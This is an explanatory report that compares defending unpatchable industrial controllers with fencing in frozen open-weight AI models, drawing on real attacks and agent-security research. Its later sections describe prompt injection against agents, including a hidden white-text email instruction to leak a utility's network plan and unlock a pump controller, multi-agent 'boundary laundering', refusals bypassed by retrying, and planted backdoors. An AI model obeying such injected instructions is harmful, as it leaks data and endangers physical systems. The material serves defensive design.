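Passive monitoring works from a copy of the network traffic, so it cannot delay or disturb the process. It suits industrial networks because the same few machines exchange the same few commands every day, so a new connection stands out. But maintenance also produces unusual traffic, and staff sometimes turn off alarms while it lasts. An attacker who knows the maintenance schedule can act during that time. NCSC calls monitoring the last line of defence and insists that it should not replace blocking.

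An isolation plan sets out which connections to cut in an emergency and how the plant will run without them. In a flat network, the only option may be to disconnect the whole site, whereas a well-divided plant can cut off one compromised supplier and keep the others connected. Links protected by a data diode may be able to stay up, so operators elsewhere can still see the readings. Staff have to rehearse the plan, because a process may depend on an office server that nobody had thought of, and a supplier that usually works remotely may not be contracted to come on site.

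### Example: a water utility's pump controller

Suppose a small water utility has a PLC that runs the pumps filling the town's water tower. The PLC cannot be patched, and anyone who can reach it over the network can rewrite its program. The staff keep its Run switch locked. The tower holds enough water for two days, and a mechanical valve that no computer controls releases excess pressure.

The utility divides its systems into four zones. The office zone has email, billing and reports. The buffer zone has a copy of the pump readings and a gateway for remote maintenance. The control zone contains the supervisory server, the operators' screens and the engineering workstation, the computer for programming the PLC. The PLC, its sensors and the pump motors form the pump zone, for which the utility sets a target level of 3.

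| From | To | What may pass | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | Supervisory server | Water level, pressure and pump status | Firewall that allows only these two machines to communicate |
| Supervisory server | PLC | Start, stop and a target pressure between 3 and 5 bar | Protocol gateway that rejects all other commands and values |
| Engineering workstation | PLC | A new program | Blocked except during planned work, when a technician opens the connection and turns the switch |
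| Supervisory server | Buffer zone | A copy of the readings | Data diode |
| Office computers | Buffer zone | Requests for stored readings | Individual logins |
| Supplier | Engineering workstation | A recorded maintenance session | Gateway in the buffer zone that requires a second proof of identity and stays closed between jobs |

Suppose an intruder takes over a clerk's laptop with a malicious email attachment. The laptop has no route to the PLC, so the intruder can't immediately exploit the PLC's flaw. The intruder can still do a lot of damage in the office, such as locking the billing records for ransom or falsifying reports based on the stored readings. Those readings also show when the pumps run, and the file server may hold network plans and the supplier's contact details.

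The intruder's most promising way further in is the remote maintenance gateway. The data diode does not protect this route, because the gateway is a separate, two-way connection. The gateway requires a second proof of identity and is closed most of the time, so a stolen password is not enough. But the intruder could exploit a flaw in the gateway or take over a session while the supplier is working. Either would give the intruder access to the engineering workstation. If a technician had left the switch in the programming position and the connection open, the intruder could then rewrite the PLC's program.

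With the switch in the Run position, the intruder could still try to move from the workstation to the supervisory server and order the pumps to stop. The protocol gateway would pass this command because operators need it every day. The intruder might also show the operators false readings. The two days of water in the tower would then matter more than any network safeguard, provided that someone checked the level with an independent gauge and knew how to run the pumps by hand.

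### Old devices behind new ones

This arrangement leaves the old PLC in service but makes it depend on newer devices. Under NCSC's guidance, operators should therefore treat obsolete products as untrusted and never use them to implement security controls. For instance, the utility should not rely on an old PLC's built-in filter to separate two zones.

The devices at the boundary, by contrast, have to be kept up to date. The NCSC wants operators to update them by default and replace them before the manufacturer ends support. This is much more realistic than demanding the same of a PLC, because staff can often service a firewall without stopping the pumps. Segmentation therefore moves patching from the controllers to equipment that the plant can take offline. If nobody patches the firewall, the plant may be worse off than it was without segmentation, because its operators believe the old controllers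 are safe.

NCSC regards even good segmentation as temporary and tells organisations to set a timeline for replacing obsolete equipment. The safeguards cost money every year, and the people who understand the old devices retire. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also recommends setting firm dates for taking unsupported devices out of service and forecasting which others will lose support in the next twelve months. The NCSC principles are goals, not minimum requirements, but governments can make replacement mandatory. Without such pressure, operators can easily keep relying on a temporary safeguard for as long as the machine runs.

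### What happened in real attacks

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were meant to shut the process down if it became dangerous. The intruders took over an engineering workstation connected to them and tried to install their own code with malware now known as Triton. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut down the plant, which led to the attack's discovery. The security company FireEye described the case that December and advised plants to separate safety networks from other networks. That separation had failed at this plant. The controllers also had a simpler safeguard, a key switch much like Rockwell's, but someone had left it in the programming position.

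The FrostyGoop malware sends commands to controllers over Modbus and does not need a flaw in their software. In January 2024, attackers used it against a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, cutting off heat to more than 600 apartment buildings for almost two days in freezing weather. In findings published that July, the security company Dragos concluded that the attackers had probably entered through a vulnerable router on the internet. The router, management servers and heating controllers were not adequately segmented from one another, so the attackers could send commands directly to the controllers. They also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that prevented operators from monitoring them.

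The attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 show how a plant's network boundary can fail. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms. Each had a firewall that also handled remote access, with a login page that was open to the internet and did not require a second proof of identity. Some of the firewalls had known flaws that went unfixed for long periods. Many farms had divided their networks into segments, but the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall that enforced the division, so they could reach every segment.

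Inside, the attackers found control devices with default passwords. They loaded corrupted firmware onto some and deleted the files on others. Some of the devices could check the digital signature of new firmware, but nobody had switched this feature on. Switching it on might not have helped, because the installed versions had a flaw that let an attacker bypass the check. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

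The same attackers also tried to erase computers at a large heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The plant's security software had placed decoy files on the computers and monitored them for changes. When the malware began to overwrite these files, the software stopped it on more than 100 machines. This came very late, after intruders had been in the network between March and July and the software had detected a probable attempt to steal passwords.

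CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attacker reached a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, through a private mobile network that many operators would have considered safe. The grid operator used the network to communicate with remote equipment. It was separate from the internet, but any device on it could contact any other. The attacker entered it from a wind farm and reached a PLC at the heating plant that had a default password and a second connection to the plant's internal network. Using this PLC as a gateway, the attacker stopped three Siemens PLCs and set passwords that kept the staff from restarting them. The steam turbine shut down, but customers did not lose heat or electricity.

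The plant's main firewall had withstood several login attempts, but a PLC with a modem gave the attacker a second, unguarded way in. The grid operator had required a serial connection for its own communication with the wind farm but had no rule for the mobile router's administration page. Monitoring also failed. The traffic logs recorded the attacker's scan of the plant's network eight days before the attack, but the staff initially blamed the shutdown on contractors. CERT Polska now recommends treating a private mobile network as untrusted and blocking direct communication between the devices on it. In July 2026, the FBI, CISA and other agencies had listed private mobile networks among the ways to isolate cellular modems, without mentioning this precaution.

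Their advisory concerned attackers linked to Iran who had reached PLCs directly over the internet, often with the manufacturers' own programming software. At one American site, the attackers left the normal program running but added instructions that overrode its safety limits. Elsewhere they disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. After such an attack, a utility has to check a backup before restoring it, because the backup may contain the altered program. Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs* reports an August 2026 warning from US agencies that attackers also use AI-assisted scripts to find vulnerable Siemens PLCs.

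Late that July, an attack hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely culprit. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, a pump stopped working. Residents used stored water while workers took manual control, and water was flowing again within a couple of hours, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). The city of Plymouth found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that officials disconnected them from the cellular network and switched to manual operation.

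In the same week, the FBI and EPA warned of attacks on water utilities in at least seven states. Some utilities had lost pressure or flooded, and the damage depended partly on whether staff could run the equipment by hand. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the agencies did not connect these attacks to the ones in Minnesota. Tenable, a security company, says no one has confirmed that the Minnesota attackers used Rockwell's unpatchable flaw. The controllers in the seven-state warning are not on Rockwell's list of affected products. If a controller is open to the internet and has a weak password, an attacker can take it over without knowing of any flaw.

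### How much the safeguards help

All of these plants lacked at least one basic safeguard, so the attacks show more about the harm that gaps can cause than about how well a complete set of safeguards would work. Successful defences are also seldom reported. Insurance data avoid some of this bias. A 2025 analysis of breach and claims records by Dragos and the insurance broker Marsh McLennan associated incident response planning, well-divided networks and network monitoring with risk reductions of up to about 16% to 19% each. These reductions are modest for measures so central to industrial security. They are also correlations, and companies that plan for incidents are probably more careful in other ways. Dragos sells industrial monitoring, so it has an interest in the result.

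The Polish attacks allow a narrower but cleaner comparison. At some of the farms, the operators' computers still had the default administrator password from installation, and the attackers logged in and erased data. At others, the password was different, and the attackers failed to break it and left the computers undamaged. The attackers and the type of computer were the same, so the password probably made the difference. The attacks don't allow a similar comparison for segmentation, because the attackers already controlled the firewalls that were supposed to keep the segments apart.

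## Where does the industrial comparison hold for AI models, and where does it fail?

At the smaller of the two Polish heating plants, the main firewall withstood the attacker's login attempts, but the attacker came in through a PLC with its own modem. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers took over the firewalls themselves. These failures show what a compensating control needs in order to work:

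1. All relevant traffic has to cross the boundary.
2. Whoever controls the boundary has to want to prevent the harm.
3. They have to be able to describe legitimate traffic in advance, so that they can block everything else.
4. They have to be able to update the device at the boundary, because it faces attackers in place of the equipment behind it.

A water company that spends enough can meet all four conditions for its PLCs. Whether they can be met for an open-weight model depends mainly on who has the copy.

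### What old controllers and frozen models have in common

AI models, like industrial products, can stay in use long after their makers lose interest in them. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked computers that were open to the internet and ran Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, turned up on 360 of 362 days, as did a model from Mistral. The study describes a "deploy-and-leave pattern", in which some operators install a common model and then change little. But half of the model names appeared on 18 days or fewer, and a name that appears every day may come from different machines on different days.

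Careful operators also keep old models, for much the same reasons that industrial plants keep old equipment. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that customers of hosting services use old and new versions of open models side by side. A plausible reason is that they have already tested the old version, adjusted their prompts and brought the costs under control. The study covers a single period, so it cannot show how quickly customers switch.

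Attackers can study both technologies at leisure by buying a used PLC or downloading a model's weights, and much of what they learn applies wherever the same product is in use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that many applications depend on a few open models, so one unresolved flaw can cause related failures in many places. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, produced the framework together.

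Protection then has to come from outside the system. NCSC calls a plant's boundary its primary defence against external threats. Tse and colleagues explain that with open models, the work of checking users and monitoring use passes from the developer to the websites that distribute the model and the companies that deploy it.

### A boundary that all traffic must cross

A PLC is in one place and has a limited number of cables and radio links. The owner may overlook one, but a thorough search can find it. If the owner closes or guards every route, outsiders cannot reach that PLC. They could buy an identical one to practise on, but it would not be connected to the town's pumps.

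A copy of an AI model, however, is as useful to an attacker as the original, because the ability to write a working exploit is in the weights. Anyone with the files can make another copy for little more than the price of storage, and a boundary around one copy has no effect on the rest. The industrial comparison holds for harm that a model does through its holder's own systems, such as when an agent leaks the holder's files after a prompt injection, because the attacker has to reach that copy. It fails for harm that people do with the model's abilities, because any copy will do.

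Hardware requirements partly limit the second kind of harm. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most misuse of the largest open models. This barrier weakens as smaller models catch up.

### Someone in charge who wants to prevent the harm

Industrial standards such as IEC 62443 assume the owner is one of the defenders. A water company, for example, has to deal with the complaints and pay for the repairs if its pumps stop. A firewall could not protect a town from being poisoned by its own water company, because the company could switch the firewall off.

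With open weights, this far-fetched case becomes ordinary. A criminal who downloads a model also controls everything around it. He can leave out the input filter, which is a separate program, instead of having to defeat it. Casper and colleagues exclude output filters from their list of research problems for open models, partly because users can disable them easily.

### Traffic that the owner can describe in advance

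The protocol gateway in front of the utility's pump controller works because an engineer can list the few commands and values it should accept. Encoding can hide a field's contents, but NCSC recommends decoding the data and checking the value inside.

A language model accepts any text, and nobody can list all the harmful inputs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares this problem with the older one of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database carries them out. Programmers can prevent this by marking the user's entry as data, which the database never treats as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. A job applicant could hide a sentence in a CV telling a screening model to approve the CV. If a filter blocked that sentence, the applicant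 could rephrase it in endless ways.

Even a filter that interpreted every sentence perfectly would have trouble catching misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a phishing email about an urgent deadline. The email may be unremarkable because the malicious content is on the web page it links to, which the model writing the email isn't shown. The only sure way to make a model refuse such requests would be to make it refuse to write any emails.

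A holder can recover some predictability by checking what a model does instead of what it reads or writes. A shop's customer service agent may write any sentence, but its refund tool can accept only an order number and an amount no higher than the price paid. David C recommends such safeguards, which follow fixed rules instead of relying on a language model. But like the pump controller's gateway, they cannot stop a harmful command within the permitted range, such as a refund to a customer who is owed nothing. And if the model advises a person, there may be no action for a rule to check.

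### A boundary device that its owner can update

This condition is the easiest for open-weight models to meet, because a holder can replace filters, serving software and the rules for an agent's tools without changing the weights.

Many holders may not update the software that runs their models, even though they easily could. On the open servers in *Ollama in the Wild*, versions of the Ollama software stayed visible even longer than models did. Half of the 313 versions appeared on at least 114 days, and 39% appeared on 180 days or more. People who leave such a server open to the internet are probably less careful than most holders, but the figures suggest that some holders do neglect these updates.

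### The same model in three hands

Suppose a hospital, a hosting company and a fraudster all download the same model on the same day. The three copies have identical flaws.

The hospital uses its copy as an agent that reads referral letters and books appointments. All the agent's traffic passes through the hospital's servers, and the hospital wants to keep patients' records private. It cannot predict what the letters will say, but it can specify which calendars the agent may change and which records it may open, and it can update these rules at any time. The hospital's position is close to the water company's, and the boundary belongs around the model. A doctor who runs another copy on a laptop and pastes in patients' letters would bypass that boundary, as a forgotten modem would.

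The hosting company sells access to its copy over the internet. Every request crosses its servers, so it has most of the powers that the developer gave up, such as keeping logs, adding filters and closing accounts. It may be less eager to use them than the hospital, because it earns money from each request and the victims of misuse are usually strangers. Its traffic is also much harder to predict, since customers may use the model for anything. But it can review a customer's history, and *AI safety is not a model property* argues that an analyst who can look back over hundreds of requests has a much easier task than a model that has to judge each one as it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore propose monitoring and reporting standards for everyone who hosts a model, open or closed. However, a host's controls affect only people who use its service, and a banned customer can try another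 host or download the weights.

The fraudster runs his copy on his own computer and uses it to write phishing emails. No safeguard around this copy will work, because he controls the computer and wants the harm to happen. The safeguards have to be around the target instead. His emails have to pass through the victim's mail server, whose owner wants to stop them and can update the filter. Narayanan and Kapoor consider email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses the best defences against phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message. The filter still has to handle open-ended language, but unlike the model, it can also check the link. If the victim is deceived anyway, the bank may still be able to stop the payment, and payments are much more uniform than emails.

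| Condition | Hospital | Hosting company | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant traffic crosses the boundary | Yes, unless staff use other copies | Yes, until customers leave | Not around the model, but often at the target |
| Whoever controls the boundary wants to prevent the harm | Yes | Partly | The fraudster does not, but the target does |
| Legitimate traffic is predictable | Actions are, text is not | Rarely, though account histories help | Depends on the target: payments more than emails |
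| The boundary device can receive updates | Yes | Yes | Only at the target |
| Where the boundary must lie | Around the model | At the service | Around the target |

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside models. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to such blanket statements because some safeguards belong in the model. This objection is fair for models still in development, but developers can no longer add safeguards to frozen ones.

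### Does the comparison give false comfort?

The misuse that governments fear most, such as serious cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, would come mainly from people who run the model themselves. Better filters cannot stop these attackers, because they are the ones who would have to install them. When users are hostile, frozen models are therefore harder to manage than the unpatchable controllers that engineers have protected for decades.

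But many flaws can cause harm without a hostile holder. Prompt injection, planted behaviour and ordinary errors mostly hurt holders who want to prevent them, and the industrial methods are useful to these holders. The methods also help against hostile users when the target is the system inside the boundary. If an attacker used a frozen model to attack the utility's pump controller, the protocol gateway would reject a forbidden command whether a person or a model had written it.

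How well targets in general can defend themselves is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, found little concrete evidence on the effectiveness of measures to make society more resilient to AI-related harm. These measures are also expensive for people who had no say in the release. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such defences but concede that they impose a great cost on the rest of society. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of that cost, but see no legal way to make them.

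Tse and colleagues want developers to consider these defences before release. In their view, whether a model's risk is acceptable may depend on whether a society can absorb the harm. This is reasonable in principle but hard to apply to open weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, emphasises that open models spread across borders. A developer therefore cannot confine a release to places with strong defences.

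### Are removable safeguards worthless?

Developers sometimes publish a filter alongside a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) says that such external safeguards "can be trivially disabled". It still lists three uses for them: preventing accidental harm, protecting against unsophisticated users, and giving other developers safeguards to build into their products.

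The case is strong for accidents and for other developers. The hospital has no reason to remove a filter that catches dangerous dosages, and a small software company might otherwise have no filter. These users want the protection, so it does not matter much that they could remove it.

The claim about unsophisticated users is weaker. Many people lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but they may not have to do it themselves. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. Someone in a more capable group can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else to download.

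Safeguards inside the model may also take little skill to bypass. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Removable safeguards still deter some people. An unskilled user has to find a modified copy and a computer that can run it, and trust a file from a stranger who may have hidden malicious code in it. The user also has to be able to act on the answers. Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A patient person with no technical skill may easily find a modified model but lack the laboratory or money to carry out a plan. Someone acting on impulse may give up at the first refusal. A removable safeguard is therefore more likely to stop the impulsive person, but only while modified copies take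 some effort to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers the removal of models from sites such as Hugging Face a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, so a safeguard's effect depends partly on what those sites allow.

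## How can an organisation fence in a frozen model that it runs itself?

A careful holder such as the hospital controls everything around its copy of a model but cannot trust the model itself. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation should assume an attacker can make the model produce any output, and build the surrounding software so that its rules hold whatever the model produces. The paper compares the model to a person with an account on a shared computer. That person may fall for a phishing email, but the operating system should still keep them out of other people's files.

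In industrial terms, the model belongs in its own zone, like the old PLC, with safeguards on the few conduits that lead out of it. Because a model has to read what outsiders write, its zone mainly limits the damage an attack can do once it gets in, whereas the PLC's zone mainly keeps attackers out.

### A maintenance assistant for the water utility

The water utility with the unpatchable pump controller also has a clerk who turns suppliers' emails about spare parts, service visits and recalls into work orders for the technicians. Suppose the utility downloads an open-weight model and sets it up as an agent that reads these emails and drafts the work orders.

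The utility divides the agent into parts. A mail program copies each supplier message and passes on its text. An inference server, the computer that runs the model, reads the text and returns a proposed action. A broker, an ordinary program with fixed rules, decides whether to carry out the proposal. None of these parts is connected to the control zone or the pump zone.

| From | To | What may pass | Safeguard |
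|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox | Inference server | The text of one message at a time | Mail program that removes attachments, pictures and formatting |
| Inference server | Broker | A proposed action in a fixed format | Firewall that blocks all other outgoing connections |
| Broker | Work-order system | Up to 20 drafts a day, each with a listed machine, a listed task and parts worth at most $500 | Account that can create drafts but cannot issue, change or delete orders |
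| Broker | Mail server | A standard request for missing details | List of supplier addresses that only staff can change |
| Work-order system | Technicians | A work order | Approval by a supervisor |

### A model without passwords

The inference server has no route to the internet and stores no passwords. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a copy without network access cannot contact an attacker by itself, even if somebody has planted malicious behaviour in its weights. The harm depends on what the surrounding software authorises the model to do. The maintenance assistant cannot open documents on the file server because it has no account there.

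The isolation also limits the damage if the serving software has an ordinary security flaw. An intruder who exploited the flaw would be on a computer that held some supplier emails and could contact only the broker.

Before putting the model into service, the utility records a hash of the weights. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the file produces a different string. The server recalculates the hash whenever it loads the model and stops if the result differs from the recorded one. This check detects a damaged or replaced file, but not a backdoor that was already there when the utility recorded the hash.

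Malicious behaviour can also be hidden outside the weights. The places Matsuoka lists include start-up instructions, tool descriptions, plug-ins and the notes that some agents keep between sessions. The utility can hash the files that should never change. It should keep the hashes on a machine that the agent cannot write to, or an intruder could replace both a file and its hash.

### What the broker checks

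The broker has the passwords, and the model does not. The model can only fill in a form that names an operation, a destination and an amount, and the broker checks each entry against an allow-list. The broker also counts the model's proposals, because an action that is harmless once may do a lot of harm when repeated a thousand times. For example, 20,000 false drafts could prevent a supervisor from finding the real ones, while twenty would only be annoying.

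Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built such a broker for a security team. A 14-billion-parameter open-weight model read security alerts and could propose six kinds of action, such as blocking an internet address, stopping a process or disabling a user account. The model never wrote a computer command. Separate software checked the target the model had named, inserted it into a prepared command and inspected the result. It also enforced a waiting time before repeating an action against the same target.

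Koutidis and colleagues simulated three kinds of attack, which produced 54 alerts and 41 proposed actions. In the password-guessing attack, all 36 proposals were correct. In another, the model proposed stopping a process but named the wrong target, in a form that the software would have rejected. In the last, it should have disabled a hijacked user account, but instead it made four proposals to block the attacker's address. The allow-list limited the model to known actions but permitted this wrong one, so only the person approving the proposals could have noticed that the account was still open. The researchers required manual approval for every action, carried none of them out, and have not tried the system on industrial equipment.

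### Links, approvals and the isolation switch

Opening a web link sends information to the site's owner. A hijacked agent can put a customer's name or a password into the web address, and the owner receives it as soon as the agent requests the page. The page may also contain further instructions for the agent. The broker therefore has no operation for opening links, and staff who view the drafts see addresses as plain text, so their software doesn't open them either.

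*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) measured this risk in agents running on eight open-weight models. When a hidden instruction told the agents to open an attacker's web address, they did so in 85 of 168 attempts. The IPIGuard defence, which approves read-only tools in advance, still let 69 attempts succeed. CaMeL and CapLite, two defences that check the destination or origin of the data, blocked every attempt.

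Some steps need a person's approval because nobody can undo them, such as deleting a record, sending an email, or sending a technician to switch off a pump. Approval works badly if people have to give it too often. Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which users grant requests out of habit, and note that malicious software can exploit it. The utility therefore asks for approval only when a draft becomes a real order. The supervisor sees the supplier's original message beside the draft because a hijacked model's summary could hide the reason to refuse.

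Finally, the utility needs a switch that disables the broker's accounts and closes the conduits, and it must work without the agent's cooperation. Using it causes little disruption because the clerk can go back to writing the orders by hand. But an action may already be under way when the switch is used. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) advises against treating a request to cancel as proof that the action has stopped, so the staff also have to check recent orders and sent messages. Before restarting the agent, they delete the malicious email and any notes the agent has saved, because otherwise the same instruction could take effect again.

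### A hidden instruction with and without the zones

An attacker takes over a supplier's email account and sends the utility a message about a late delivery of pump seals. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the attacker instructs the assistant to reply with the utility's network plan, open a web address for further details, and order a technician to turn the pump controller's switch to the programming position at two o'clock and open the maintenance connection.

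In the first case, the utility has given the agent the clerk's own account, with access to the mailbox, the shared files, the web and the work-order system. The model reads the white text like any other text and follows it. It sends the network plan and opens the page, and the attacker learns from the page's address that the instruction worked. It then issues the work order, which looks normal to the technician because it comes from the utility's own system, and the technician turns the switch. The attacker still has to get through the remote maintenance gateway, but the switch no longer protects the PLC from a new program. A firewall between the office and the pumps would have made no difference, because the agent never contacted the PLC and the technician turned the switch by hand.

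With the zones in place, the same model reads the same message and may be just as fooled. But it has no network plan to send, and the broker cannot send files or open links. The order also fails, because changing the controller's switch is not on the list of tasks. The broker records the three rejected proposals, which gives the staff reason to look at the message. The mail program has removed the formatting, so they can also read the white paragraph.

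A cleverer attacker would ask for something on the list. The model might draft a routine pump inspection and put the request about the switch in the notes for the technician. The broker cannot judge free text any better than another filter can, so the supervisor has to notice the request. The utility can also forbid anyone to turn the switch based only on a written order, and require technicians to call the control room on a known number first. The attacker could still waste an afternoon by getting the utility to inspect a healthy pump.

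### What CaMeL protects and what it costs

The broker checks each action separately. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and academic researchers introduced in 2025, also fixes the sequence of actions before the agent reads anything from outside. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. The two can be copies of the same model.

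If a clerk asks for a work order based on the latest supplier email, the privileged model might write a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the part number and date, and creates a draft with those values. A hidden instruction in the email can make the quarantined model return the wrong part number, but it can't add a step that sends a file. The software that runs the program also records where each value came from, so it can enforce any rule the owner has set against sending private data to people who have no right to see it.

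Xu and colleagues tested CaMeL and several later defences on 15 open-weight models, most small enough to run on a single good graphics card. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks, and added hidden instructions meant to make the agent misuse a tool. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes permissions, plans or constraints, which ordinary code then enforces. CapLite, which Xu and colleagues designed, takes its rules from the tools' descriptions. It fixes in advance which changes the agent will make and, for example, allows a payment only if the user named the recipient and the amount.

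| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped more than 99% of the attacks that had worked on undefended agents, but agents using it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. Much of this loss occurred because the models wrote programs that CaMeL could not run. IBM's Granite-4.2-8B failed to produce a runnable program in 68% of cases. The loss was much smaller with Google's Gemma-4-12B, which writes these programs reliably and completed 55.5% of the tasks under attack with CaMeL, compared with 63.4% without it. An organisation should therefore test the defence with the model it plans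 to use.

CapLite's perfect score comes from its rules, which do not depend on the model resisting attacks. But the rules do not cover the text of a message, and Xu and colleagues left out attacks that only try to insert a sentence into the agent's answer, because CapLite does not prevent them. All the results come from one benchmark. The maintenance assistant starts work when an email arrives, so no trusted user has named a recipient. The central rule would need changing for this case, and the utility would have to provide its own list of suppliers.

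Without these defences, a more capable open model can be less safe. Of 929 attacks, 63 succeeded against the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models tested and 278 against the largest, presumably because the larger model was better at carrying out any instruction, including a malicious one.

More capable models do seem to lose less performance under the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried CaMeL with five closed models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. The share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The strongest open models may do similarly well, but a small utility is more likely to run one of the models that Xu and colleagues tested.

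### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and the protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants and told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. One database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated the entry as untrusted data. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the data to the outside address.

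The researchers call this "boundary laundering". They prove that any such hierarchy of two or more agents is vulnerable if one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely use results in their requests to each other. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each request one channel for instructions and another for data, and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests on an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed.

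The utility would face this problem if it added a purchasing agent that acted on the maintenance assistant's drafts. The notes in a draft may be copied word for word from a supplier's email, so the purchasing agent would have to treat them as data, even though they came from a system inside the utility.

### Agent software with operating-system protections

Few organisations will write all this software themselves. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular open-source agent programs that people run on their own computers: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They looked for protections that operating systems have had for decades, such as separating users. They also tried 16 attacks, mostly with the programs on their recommended settings. Some attacks came from a person messaging the agent and others from a malicious add-on. The agents used an open-weight Qwen model, and the researchers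 counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, the most popular program. Eleven succeeded against NemoClaw, and seven each against IronClaw and Nanobot, though four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot. Changing the model helped little. When the researchers repeated the tests on IronClaw with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, both models complied with most of the attacks.

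NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sealed-off part of the computer and filters its network connections. These measures protected the stored passwords and the agent's own program files, and NemoClaw was the only one of the four programs to block requests to arbitrary web addresses. But an attacker could make the agent send messages to strangers, because it had a messaging account for talking to its user and nothing restricted whom else it could contact. A list of permitted destinations therefore has to cover email and chat as well as the web. All four programs had this weakness, and all four also let one user obtain another user's data.

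### Gateways at a scientific facility

Scientific laboratories have begun to give agents control of physical equipment. Du and colleagues describe how agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago, help to align instruments, run scans and diagnose faults. They regard an agent as a fallible operator and do not rely on it to obey safety limits. Limits on movement, speed and exposure belong in the equipment or its control software, which should reject a forbidden command whatever the agent intended.

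One recommended safeguard is a separate gateway between agents and the control system. It would let agents read a chosen set of values and change only those that a particular task requires. An agent could not remove this restriction by rewriting its own code, because the gateway runs elsewhere. The gateway could also record the agents' commands and limit their rate.

Some tools already in use at the facility apply parts of this idea. BAIT MCP passes agents' commands to a server that performs one operation at a time. During a scan, the server rejects an agent's command to move a motor but still lets the agent read the motor's position. It cannot stop a command that reaches the motor by another route. BAIT MCP's designers left human approval to the agent software, so if a laboratory connects an agent without an approval step, the agent can send commands that nobody has approved.

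Osprey, another system at the facility, gives agents access to the particle accelerator, which has a few million control channels and no natural internal boundaries. Most of its uses are read-only. When an agent is allowed to change a setting, Osprey checks the channel against a list and the new value against a limit, as the utility's protocol gateway does.

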